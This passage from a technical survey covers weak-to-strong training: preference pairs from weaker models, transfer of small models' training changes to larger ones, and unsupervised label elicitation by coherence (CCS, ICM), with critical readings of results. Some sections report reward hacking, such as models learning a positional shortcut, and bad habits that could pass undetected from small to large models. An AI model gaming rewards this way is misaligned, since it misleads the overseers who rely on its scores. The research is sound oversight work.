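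Pan and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with delta learning. With the rejected answers held fixed, better chosen answers consistently improved the student, while changing the rejected answers made little difference. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that better chosen answers stopped helping once they were about as good as the student's. Sun and colleagues' results fit Pan and colleagues' view somewhat better. As the average score of their chosen model rose from 58.7 to 62.7 to 67.2, the student's gain rose from 0.8 to 2.2 to 4.7 points. The gap between the chosen and rejected models did not follow the same order, at 11.4, 9.3 and 11.9 points, though three pairs are too few to settle the matter.

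Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time in data from Hugging Face and 60% in data from HELM, another collection of benchmark results. Both figures are about double the baseline or higher. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or an architecture, were similar in size, or were both accurate. A strong student is therefore likely to share more errors with the better of two weak teachers than with the worse one, which is the harmful case.

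Choosing teachers from a different model family helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. These correlations also reflect claims that are hard for every model, so they don't directly measure the theorem's overlap. They still make it unsafe to assume that errors point in random directions.

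More data from the same two teachers doesn't reduce the overlap, because the student only follows v more exactly. The style differences that Curci and colleagues describe are a similar problem. In their experiments, students trained on data from a fixed pair of models learned to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often than students trained on judged data from many models, but they scored worse on benchmarks.

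### Weak pairs for a reasoning model

The theorem also treats quality as a single number, but a reasoning trace can combine a sensible plan with careless arithmetic. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of quality delta. The generator-level delta is the difference in ability between the model that writes the chosen traces and the model that writes the rejected ones. The sample-level delta is the difference in quality between the two traces in one pair. It varies from problem to problem even when the two models stay the same.

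Their student was Nemotron-8B, a model already trained to reason. They first compared weak and strong pairs on mathematics. In the weak pairs, the chosen trace came from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, and nobody checked the answers. In the strong pairs, both traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and a checker had found the chosen one correct and the rejected one incorrect.

DPO improved the student by a similar amount whether the chosen traces came from DeepSeek-R1 or s1-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen traces helped when they came from DeepSeek-R1 and hurt when they came from s1-7B. The weak teachers, s1-7B and s1-3B, scored 18.5% and 4.8% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with the student's 61.0%, and s1-7B beat the student on only one of the seven mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K. This makes the experiment better evidence for delta learning than *Olmo 3*, where the chosen answers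 came from a model stronger than the student.

Correct answers still affected which problems the student saw, because Lee and colleagues took their 16,500 training problems from those for which DeepSeek-R1 had produced both a correct and an incorrect trace.

Next, they kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used six different chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. A larger generator-level delta made little difference in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but steadily improved results in science and coding. An AI judge, GPT-OSS-120b, also rated the traces from 1 to 5 on five aspects of their reasoning. On step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before), the chosen trace scored higher than the rejected one by an average of 0.96 points with s1-7B, rising to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

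Lee and colleagues attribute the gains outside mathematics to these larger differences in reasoning quality. But the rejected model stayed the same, so every increase in the delta was also an increase in the quality of the chosen traces. Nemotron-49B was no better than the student on AIME 2024 (60.4%), but it was far better on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (77.0% against 57.7%), and on coding (27.7% against 12.1%). The student therefore gained most where the chosen model was ahead of it, as one would also expect if it were simply learning from a better model. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the chosen model fixed and varying the rejected one.

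### Pairs with the wrong answer on top

Lee and colleagues tested whether the student was learning which final answers are right. They sampled traces from a single model, Nemotron-4B, on 3,500 problems, then made four sets of pairs from the same problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect traces. Before training, the student averaged about 71.1% in mathematics. Training on any of the four sets raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the pairs preferred incorrect traces to correct ones. Preferring correct traces to incorrect ones worked best, and pairs in which both answers were wrong worked worst.

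In science, the two sets with incorrect rejected traces reached 57.3% and 57.1%, and the two with correct rejected traces reached 56.7% and 56.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions, but the differences are only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the final answer. To test this, they selected the pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B traces whose judge ratings had the largest sample-level delta in each aspect. With only 1,000 pairs, the student gained up to 2.3 points on hard mathematics. With 5,000, it came within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with all 16,500. Selecting by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best result.

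This is useful for saving data, but it is weak evidence that the student learns from step coherence. The 1,000 pairs with the largest difference in step coherence overlapped by 87% with the 1,000 selected by the coherence of the overall strategy, so the experiment can hardly distinguish the two. Lee and colleagues also do not describe a random selection of 5,000 pairs, which might have done as well if the student had stopped benefiting from more data. The selection also relies on a judge with 120 billion parameters, a much stronger supervisor than the models that wrote the traces.

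### Better reasoning or a general effect of training

Lee and colleagues' interpretation does not easily explain one of their results. Traces with wrong answers presumably contain more bad steps than traces with right ones. If the student learns from the quality of the steps, training it to prefer traces with wrong answers should make its reasoning worse, yet its score rose. The judge's ratings for these pairs could show whether those traces were well reasoned, but Lee and colleagues report ratings only for the pairs in the scaling experiment.

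Preference training on almost any pair might also shift a model in a useful way. DPO can lower its loss without making good reasoning more likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) describes a run in which the reward for chosen answers stopped growing late in training, while the reward for rejected ones fell sharply. A model might benefit from moving away from a smaller model's text, such as rambling or unfinished solutions, no matter which answer in the pair is rejected.

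Taken literally, "almost any pair" is wrong. Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs lowered the number of bold headings in one experiment and the student's average score in another. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pairs of which 30% had their labels flipped won only 34.5% of comparisons against a model trained on the original labels, where 50% would mean that they were equally good. (The comparison does not show whether the flipped pairs left the model worse than no training.)

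Sun and colleagues also found answer pairs that failed even though the larger model's answers were preferred as usual. The answers came from two ZeroSearch models, which had learned to search for information using another language model in place of a search engine. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the larger model's answers lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches. They suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had learned from tasks of different difficulty and so differed in ways unrelated to quality.

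These failures are compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because Lee and colleagues only swapped correct and incorrect traces from one model, whereas Geng and colleagues reversed every difference between a larger model and a smaller one. The equivalent test for Lee and colleagues' student would be to train it to prefer s1-3B's traces to s1-7B's. They report no such run, nor one with random labels, so they cannot say how much of the gain from weak pairs depends on which trace the student is trained to prefer.

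The differences between the four sets may also be partly due to chance. When Sun and colleagues retrained their adapters with three random seeds, the merged model's average reasoning score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points with one merging method and 0.9 with another. Training on Lee and colleagues' worst set raised the student's score by 0.8 points, and training on their best set raised it by 1.1 points more than that. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which makes a small gain more likely even if training does nothing useful.

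All the DPO results come from one student, trained on mathematics. Imitating the weak traces through SFT hurt this student, but training on pairs of the same traces with DPO helped it. The smaller differences are too uncertain to show that correctness hardly matters or that step coherence matters most.

The changes in a student's weights offer another way to test the two explanations. Sun and colleagues compared the adapters that one student learned from different pairs of models, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.46 for reasoning and 0.25 for search. In the worked example of the theorem, two unrelated pairs of teachers would give a similarity of only about 0.02, because they share only the small part that points along the truth. The pairs in the experiment must have much more in common, which could be better reasoning, a shared style, or a general effect of preference training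 on this student and these questions. Training on reversed pairs would help to distinguish these explanations. A general effect should move the weights in the same direction again, while an effect of the difference between the two models should move them in the opposite direction.

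## Transferring what a small model learned instead of what it says

Two models that supply a preference pair usually differ in much more than quality, and the student can learn from all of those differences. Comparing a small model with a copy of it saved before some stage of training isolates the effect of that stage, because whatever the two copies have in common cancels out, including many of the small model's weaknesses. A large model can then train on this effect without imitating the small model's answers.

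### The reward implied by a change in probabilities

Suppose a model earns a reward r(y) for an answer y and pays a penalty for moving away from its earlier self. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_before)

Here π is the model in training, π_before is the frozen copy and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_before(y)) over the answers that the model in training writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The best possible result is

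π_after(y) = π_before(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π_after(y) / π_before(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is better. Dropping it leaves the reward r = β log(π_after / π_before). DPO uses the same identity to fit a model to known preferences, whereas here we know the two models and compute the reward from them.

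Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but for any two copies there is some reward under which the later one would be optimal, and the log-ratio gives that reward. It reflects everything that changed during training, including changes the developers didn't want.

In the following example, a large model multiplies its own probabilities by the small model's ratios.

| Answer | Small model before | Small model after | Ratio | Large model before | Large model after |
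|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The small model still prefers B after training, and a large model that imitated it would too. But training tripled the probability of A and lowered the other two. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.6, 0.54 and 0.125, and dividing by their sum, 1.265, gives the last column. The large model now prefers A, although the small model did not prefer it before or after training. Raising the ratios to a power above 1 strengthens the effect, and squaring them brings A to 0.76.

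### From extrapolation to preference training

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) describes an early use of this idea, in which a small model's fine-tuning steers a large base model as it generates text. The large model's weights don't change, so the small models have to run alongside it every time.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, worked with weights instead of probabilities. Their method, ExPO, takes a model's weights θ before and after preference training and continues along the same line:

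θ_new = θ_after + α(θ_after − θ_before)

ExPO requires no further training. It raised the length-corrected scores of all twelve open models tested on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, by up to 4.5 points. However, ExPO can't transfer the change to a larger model, because the weights of the two models don't correspond. A ratio of probabilities can be transferred as long as both models use the same tokens.

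Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (WSPO), used that ratio to train a larger model. For each answer in a fixed data set, the loss is

[γ log(π_large / π_large,before) − log(π_small,after / π_small,before)]² / length of the answer

The loss is zero when the large model's log-ratio is 1/γ times the small model's. In one dialogue experiment, γ was 0.1, so the target was ten times the small model's log-ratio.

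In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO, which raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, another AI-judged benchmark, from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring the change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct raised the larger model's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, whereas training the larger model with DPO on the same preference data left it at 39.3%. Transferring the change from a 0.5-billion-parameter model still raised the larger model to 45.0%, although DPO had not improved the small model. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the gain grows after transfer, but a γ below 1 would amplify the change by design.

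Another group got the opposite result with WSPO. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), WSPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the same two benchmarks from 35.2 to 25.6, and Llama3-8B-Instruct's from 26.5 to 18.1. That paper's own method uses the log-ratio to choose tokens while the small model writes, then trains the large model on the resulting answers. It raised the averages to 52.7 and 41.6. The log-ratio can evidently be useful, but WSPO's benefit seems to depend heavily on the models or the settings.

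### Direct On-Policy Distillation

WSPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which may look little like what the large model would write. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Direct-OPD), use the large model's own solutions and apply the method to reasoning:

1. Train a small model with RLVR and keep a copy from before the training.
2. Have the large model write a solution.
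3. At every position in it, take the large model's most likely next tokens and give each the reward log π_after − log π_before, computed from the two small copies.
4. Train the large model to favour tokens with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting point.

The transfer gives a separate reward for every token, whereas RLVR gives one for a whole solution. It also needs no answer key, because the reward comes from the two small models.

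The small model in the main experiment was R1-Distill-1.5B, and its RLVR-trained version is called JustRL-1.5B. The scores below are percentages on the AIME competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before RLVR | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| Small model after RLVR | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before → after transfer | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, before → after transfer | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
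| Qwen3-4B, before → after transfer | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The last two students were already better than the trained small model, so they best test whether a model can learn from a weaker one. When R1-Distill-7B instead learned to match the small model's probabilities on its own solutions, its AIME 2024 score fell to about 50, close to the small model's level. Each AIME has only 30 problems, but all three students improved in both years.

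Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, independently developed a similar method and tested whether small and large models learn similar things from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B separately on mathematics and compared how much each run had changed the probability of every token in 2,048 solutions. The median correlation within a solution was 0.64. It was only 0.47 when they compared the trained small model with the untrained large one, as imitation does. The small model's change is therefore a better, though still rough, guide to what the large model would have learned.

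### What the transfer costs

Feng and colleagues report that the transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about 4 hours on 8 A100 GPUs, while a direct reinforcement-learning run with a comparable result used 32 GPUs for at least a week. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the small model.

The paper's other comparison includes the compute used to train the small model. On 32 GPUs, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for R1-Distill-1.5B and 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B. Training the small model and transferring what it learned to the large one therefore took roughly 5,150 GPU-hours, about half the 10,240 needed to train the large model directly. The transfer also gave the 7B model a better score than direct training for the same number of steps.

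Whether transfer saves time depends on how long the small model trains. Fu and colleagues found that transferring a change from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B took about 15% as long as 400 steps of direct reinforcement learning on the larger model. But they project that a 1,200-step run on the small model, reused for four large models, would save only about 15% in total. By these figures, the small model's run takes about 2.8 times as long as one direct run, so the method saves time only when the run is reused for at least four large models.

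### Where the small model's change stops being a guide

A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has the same ratio as answer A in the example, but the change may be noise. This becomes a problem when the large model writes text that neither small copy would be likely to produce. Feng and colleagues got their best results by training on only about the first 2,000 tokens of each solution. With 6,000 tokens, the large model moved further in the small model's direction but scored lower (45.6% compared with 48.8%). They suspect that the small models are unreliable late in a long solution.

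The best penalty strength also varied between pairs of models, and a higher average reward sometimes went with a lower test score, so a supervisor without correct answers can't use the reward to choose the settings. In the worst case, training collapses. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports a trial of a variant of the method with agents that act over many turns. After 20 updates, accuracy on both benchmarks was 0%, and on one of them every attempt ran to the length limit without completing a tool call.

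*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested which changes transfer to a student model, Qwen3-8B, which initially averaged 18.4% on eight mathematics benchmarks. Transferring the change that reinforcement learning had made to Qwen3-4B raised this average by 26.8 points, and transferring a change from supervised fine-tuning raised it by 18.2 points. Transferring the difference between the untrained 4- and 1.7-billion-parameter models raised it by only 3.4 points.

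They conclude that differences due to size alone transfer poorly. But those two models differed in ability by only 8.9 points, whereas reinforcement learning had improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 26.9 points. Across all pairs, the gap in ability between the two source models correlated strongly with the student's gain (r = 0.96), so size-based differences may transfer poorly mainly because the gaps are small.

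Whether the transfer works also depends on the student model. Changes learned by Qwen3 models hardly helped the older Qwen2.5 models and sometimes harmed them, although a change learned by a Qwen2.5-based model worked well on Qwen3-8B. One of the unsuccessful students improved on its training problems, but its accuracy on new ones stayed near zero.

### Cheaper training or supervision beyond the supervisor

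In all the main experiments, the small model learned from reliable supervision. Zhu and colleagues used preference data labelled by GPT-4. Feng and colleagues used rewards based on an answer key, which a developer could also have used to train the large model directly. Their results show that a weak model can pass a training signal to a stronger one with less compute. They don't show that the strong model can learn something beyond its supervisor's knowledge, because the supervision was already correct.

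To test that, one would train the small model only on a weak supervisor's labels, many of them wrong, then transfer the resulting change to the large model. Besides the usual weak score and ceiling, the comparison would need a large model trained directly on the same labels. The transfer would have to outperform this baseline to show that going through the small model removes some of the supervisor's errors.

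The most informative test would be whether the large model improves on its own starting accuracy on problems that the supervisor gets wrong. The researchers would have to choose all settings without true labels. They should also transfer the change from a small model trained on random rewards, because Shao and colleagues found that such rewards can improve Qwen models, and most of the models here are Qwen models or derivatives.

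The transfer itself needs no answers, so in a more hopeful version, people would train the small model on problems they can check and transfer the change using problems they can't. The test would be whether the large model improves on the harder problems more than it would if trained directly on the easy ones.

### When training also teaches a bad habit

Subtracting the earlier copy removes the mistakes the small model made before training, but not the ones that training taught it. Suppose the answer key for the café problem wrongly says £42 instead of £52. Training moves the small model's probabilities for £52, £42 and £26 from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If a large model's probabilities start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, changing them by the same ratios and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.38, 0.57 and 0.05, so the large model switches from the right answer to £42.

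The log-ratio can transfer any behaviour the small model learned, useful or not. In a simple test, Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for writing summaries of 20 to 30 tokens, and the large model learned the length limit from it. ExPO can also amplify a preference for long answers. In the preference data that Zheng and colleagues used, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. When one model was trained on 40% of the data, even a little extrapolation made its answers much longer without a lasting improvement in quality.

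A shortcut learned in training can also affect a model's answers on other tasks. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models learned to favour option A from mathematics questions where the position of the answer was a shortcut. Several then chose A more often on unrelated questions, though the test was small. A large model trained on the log-ratio of such a model would be rewarded for choosing A regardless of the question.

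*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) filters the change in the small model's probabilities using a third copy of that model, saved halfway through its training. It discards the change where the first and second halves of training pushed the probabilities in opposite directions, so the large model doesn't learn from it. This improved on Direct-OPD by 1.2 to 2.7 points on average in mathematics and coding. The filter can catch a habit that the small model had begun to unlearn, but not one caused by a systematic error in the supervision, because the rewards would reinforce that habit throughout training.

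Developers could also keep a bad habit from transferring by comparing the trained small model with a different earlier copy, one that had learned the habit but not the useful skill. The habit should then cancel out because both copies have it. Wu and colleagues saw useful improvement cancel out this way when they compared the trained Qwen3-4B with a copy from partway through its reinforcement learning. The student gained only 9.6 points instead of 26.8, because both copies already had much of the improvement. However, developers would need to know about the habit to build the right comparison copy.

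Testing the small model for bad habits takes less compute than testing the large one, but it could miss some. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no improvement from its training, yet transferring the change raised the large model's win rate by more than five points. A bad habit could likewise be too slight to notice in the small model and still have a clear effect on the large one.

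## Finding labels by internal coherence

A change transferred from a small model can carry over the errors of whoever supervised that model. Some researchers therefore use no supervisor and search for a set of labels that is coherent according to the strong model. They hope that if the model already represents which answers are right, the right labels will fit together better than wrong ones.

### A probe trained on contradictions

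*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) a year before the first weak-to-strong experiments. CCS trains a linear probe on a model's activations. It needs no true labels because it relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the café problem, and the question "Does it cost £52 to order every meal?" CCS works as follows:

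1. Write the question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the model's activations for each version.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation in the data set from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
3. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, using the loss below.

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

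The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Swapping them to 0.2 and 0.9 also gives 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which side means "true". In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate. This choice takes only one bit of information per test set, but that bit comes from the true labels, and no score can fall below 50% as a result. They also sketch a way to choose the reading without labels.

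CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten data sets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the two.

Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that activations can remain informative when a model's output is misleading. However, Burns, Ye and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the added questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. With those from UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that writes the output,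 adding the questions lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Features other than truth can also be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. A later section discusses this objection.

### Scoring labels by how well they predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, add a stronger requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the base model can predict each label from all the others. It scores a set of labelled claims as

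U = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of inconsistencies

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute each term, the base model predicts one claim's label from a prompt containing the other claims and their labels. The weight α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to the inconsistencies, which are identified by a simple rule such as "two different answers to a question can't both be true". Majority voting also relies on agreement, but only among answers to the same question, whereas mutual predictability connects labels across questions.

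Suppose the data set has four claims. Two give conflicting answers to the café problem (£52 and £26), and two give conflicting answers to how many meals a menu with three soups and four mains allows (12 and 7). The table compares three ways of labelling the claims, using invented probabilities.

| Labelling | Probability of each label given the rest | Sum of logs | Inconsistencies | U with α = 1 | U with α = 50 |
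|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true answer per question | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 | −44.6 |
| All true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 | −25.1 |
| All false | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |

A uniform labelling is easy to predict, so "all true" scores highest on predictability alone. But it contains two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, for a penalty of 4. With α at 1, this penalty puts its total score well below that of the labelling with one true answer per question.

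But Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. In this example, "all true" scores higher than the sensible labelling once α exceeds about 8.5. This fits their remark that maximising U still leaves many contradictions, which is why the search also repairs them directly. The rule allows "all false" at any α, since two rival answers can both be wrong, so only the base model's predictions can rule that labelling out.

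A labelling can be coherent and wrong even if it marks one answer per question as true. Someone who adds soups and mains instead of multiplying them still gets £52 for the first question, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both give 4 meals, but gets 7 instead of 12 for the second. If those labels were easier for the model to predict than the correct ones, ICM would select them.

### The search

Two labels for each of 2,000 claims give 2^2000 possible labellings, so ICM can't score them all. It builds up a labelling step by step:

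1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that could contradict labelled ones are up to about 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Show the base model the other labelled claims, and give the chosen claim the label that the model finds more probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two clashing claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
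5. Accept the result if U has risen. If U has changed by Δ ≤ 0, accept it anyway with probability exp(Δ/T).
6. Lower the temperature T and repeat from step 2.

The fifth step comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some bad moves early on so that the search doesn't get stuck. T starts at 10, so at first the search accepts a drop of 5 in U about 61% of the time. After 1,000 steps, T has fallen to about 1.3 and the search accepts the same drop only 2% of the time.

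Since U is a sum of log probabilities, each new label lowers it unless the label makes others easier to predict. With α at 50, a label with probability 0.8 lowers U by about 11. This explains why Wen and colleagues found that a high α made the search reject too many labels. They chose when to lower α based on the search's speed, without checking accuracy.

The search starts with eight random labels and can revise them later. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one data set fell only moderately. Starting with random labels for every example worked worse, because the search often got stuck.

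### Results against true labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues used the finished labels to fine-tune the same base model, or put them in its prompt as examples. On GSM8K, the model judged whether a proposed solution was correct. On TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions about common misconceptions, and on Alpaca, it judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the other two.

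| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from people | True labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | – | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | – | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% | – | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0% | – | 80.5% | 79.7% |

ICM nearly matched true labels and did better than labels from GPT-4o, a much more heavily trained model. On Alpaca it also beat human labels. But those labels came from one crowdworker per pair, while the test used the majority vote of four people, so ICM predicted a group's judgement slightly better than training on individual judgements did.

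The last row comes from a task at which models are much better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test posts, compared with 80% for the model with ICM labels. The task imitates supervising a model that is better than its supervisor, while still having true labels for scoring. The annotators' labels on the training posts were only 53.8% accurate, so prompting with them was close to prompting with random labels.

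ICM also improved with scale. On TruthfulQA, it did moderately worse than true labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and about as well as true labels with the 70-billion-parameter model.

Outside groups have since applied the method to subjects without an answer key in the usual sense. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to moral judgements with four open models. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian ones, where the model picks the more pleasant of two experiences.

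ICM also reportedly cut errors from 12% to 4% on a test of whether models affirm human rights for different groups. That result is less impressive than it looks because, if an error means failing to affirm a right, a model could get a perfect score by labelling every statement true, and mutual predictability already favours uniform labels.

### Why coherent labels beat equally accurate ones

To test whether any roughly accurate labels would have worked as well, Wen and colleagues randomly changed labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in the prompt. ICM's labels always worked substantially better.

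*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) repeated the comparison on a different task, predicting the opinions of particular groups. Shi Feng is also an author of the ICM paper. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's examples gave 71.7% accuracy in predicting the majority views of different countries, about the same as the 71.2% from real survey answers. Examples with equally accurate but less coherent labels gave accuracy about eight points lower, no better than giving the model no examples.

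This appears to conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which students performed well despite random errors but poorly when the errors were easy to reproduce. Those errors came from a supervisor, though, whereas ICM's come from the model itself. A wrong label that the model would have given anyway is unlikely to change its other answers, while a random one makes the task harder to recognise. The amount of data may also matter, since random errors can average out over thousands of training examples but not over the few that fit in a prompt.

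On this interpretation, coherent labels work because they cue a concept the model already has without changing it. That is good evidence for elicitation, but it also means the labels can't correct a mistake that is consistent across what the model has learned about the subject.

The model must also already have a usable concept. Mahbub and colleagues tested six models. With the smallest, OLMo-3-7B, using ICM's examples gave worse results than using no examples on three of four data sets. Even with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gains varied by group. Predictions for Turkey and Jordan improved substantially, those for Nigeria and Russia didn't improve significantly, and those for Brazil got worse.

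### An assistant trained without preference labels

Students recovered only about a tenth of the gap in reward modelling, the weakest setting in the 2023 experiments. Wen and colleagues tried ICM on the same problem at production scale, using the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet.

The original search was impractical here, because all the labelled examples have to fit in one prompt and production conversations can be thousands of tokens long. The larger version starts from the base model's own guesses and splits the data into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about. It then merges the parts and repeats.

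The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way, using the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and trained a reward model on them. They trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train a separate assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction following.

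The two assistants scored about the same on average. The unsupervised one was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. The scores came from the production reward model of Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standard and might not be higher for an assistant that surpassed it.

The reward models' own accuracy scores on the RewardBench benchmark are less favourable to ICM and depend heavily on the underlying model.

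| Unsupervised reward model | 512 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% |

Sonnet did 6% better when trained with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs than when trained on 512 human-labelled pairs, but on average it did better with 5,000 human labels than with ICM. On two hard subsets, one for chat and one for mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

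The human-supervised reward model was better at judging hard chat examples, yet it produced the assistant with the lower chat scores. Accuracy on RewardBench may be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains an assistant. The experiment shows that a capable base model can replace a few thousand preference labels for ordinary assistant behaviour, which people can already judge, but it doesn't test behaviour that people are unable to judge.

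### How much simpler methods achieve

It turns out that most of ICM's gains on the standard data sets don't require the search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested the parts of the method separately. (Fabien Roger is an author of both this work and the ICM paper.)

Their simplest technique puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of prompting with true labels. Because the label is random, the example must help by showing the model the kind of question and the form of the answer.

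Random labels did less well on GSM8K, where they reached about 61%, compared with 68% for true labels. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions in one round become the examples for the next:

1. Have the base model label some claims without examples.
2. Put eight of these claims in a prompt, four labelled true and four labelled false, and have the model label a new batch.
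3. Use labels from the new batch in a longer prompt, with 32 or 128 examples.

They also repaired contradictions after each round. On GSM8K, for instance, they marked as true the solution that the model rated most likely to be correct and any others with the same answer, and marked the rest false. The combined method closed 83–100% of the gap with prompting. Using it to fine-tune the model repeatedly closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on true labels.

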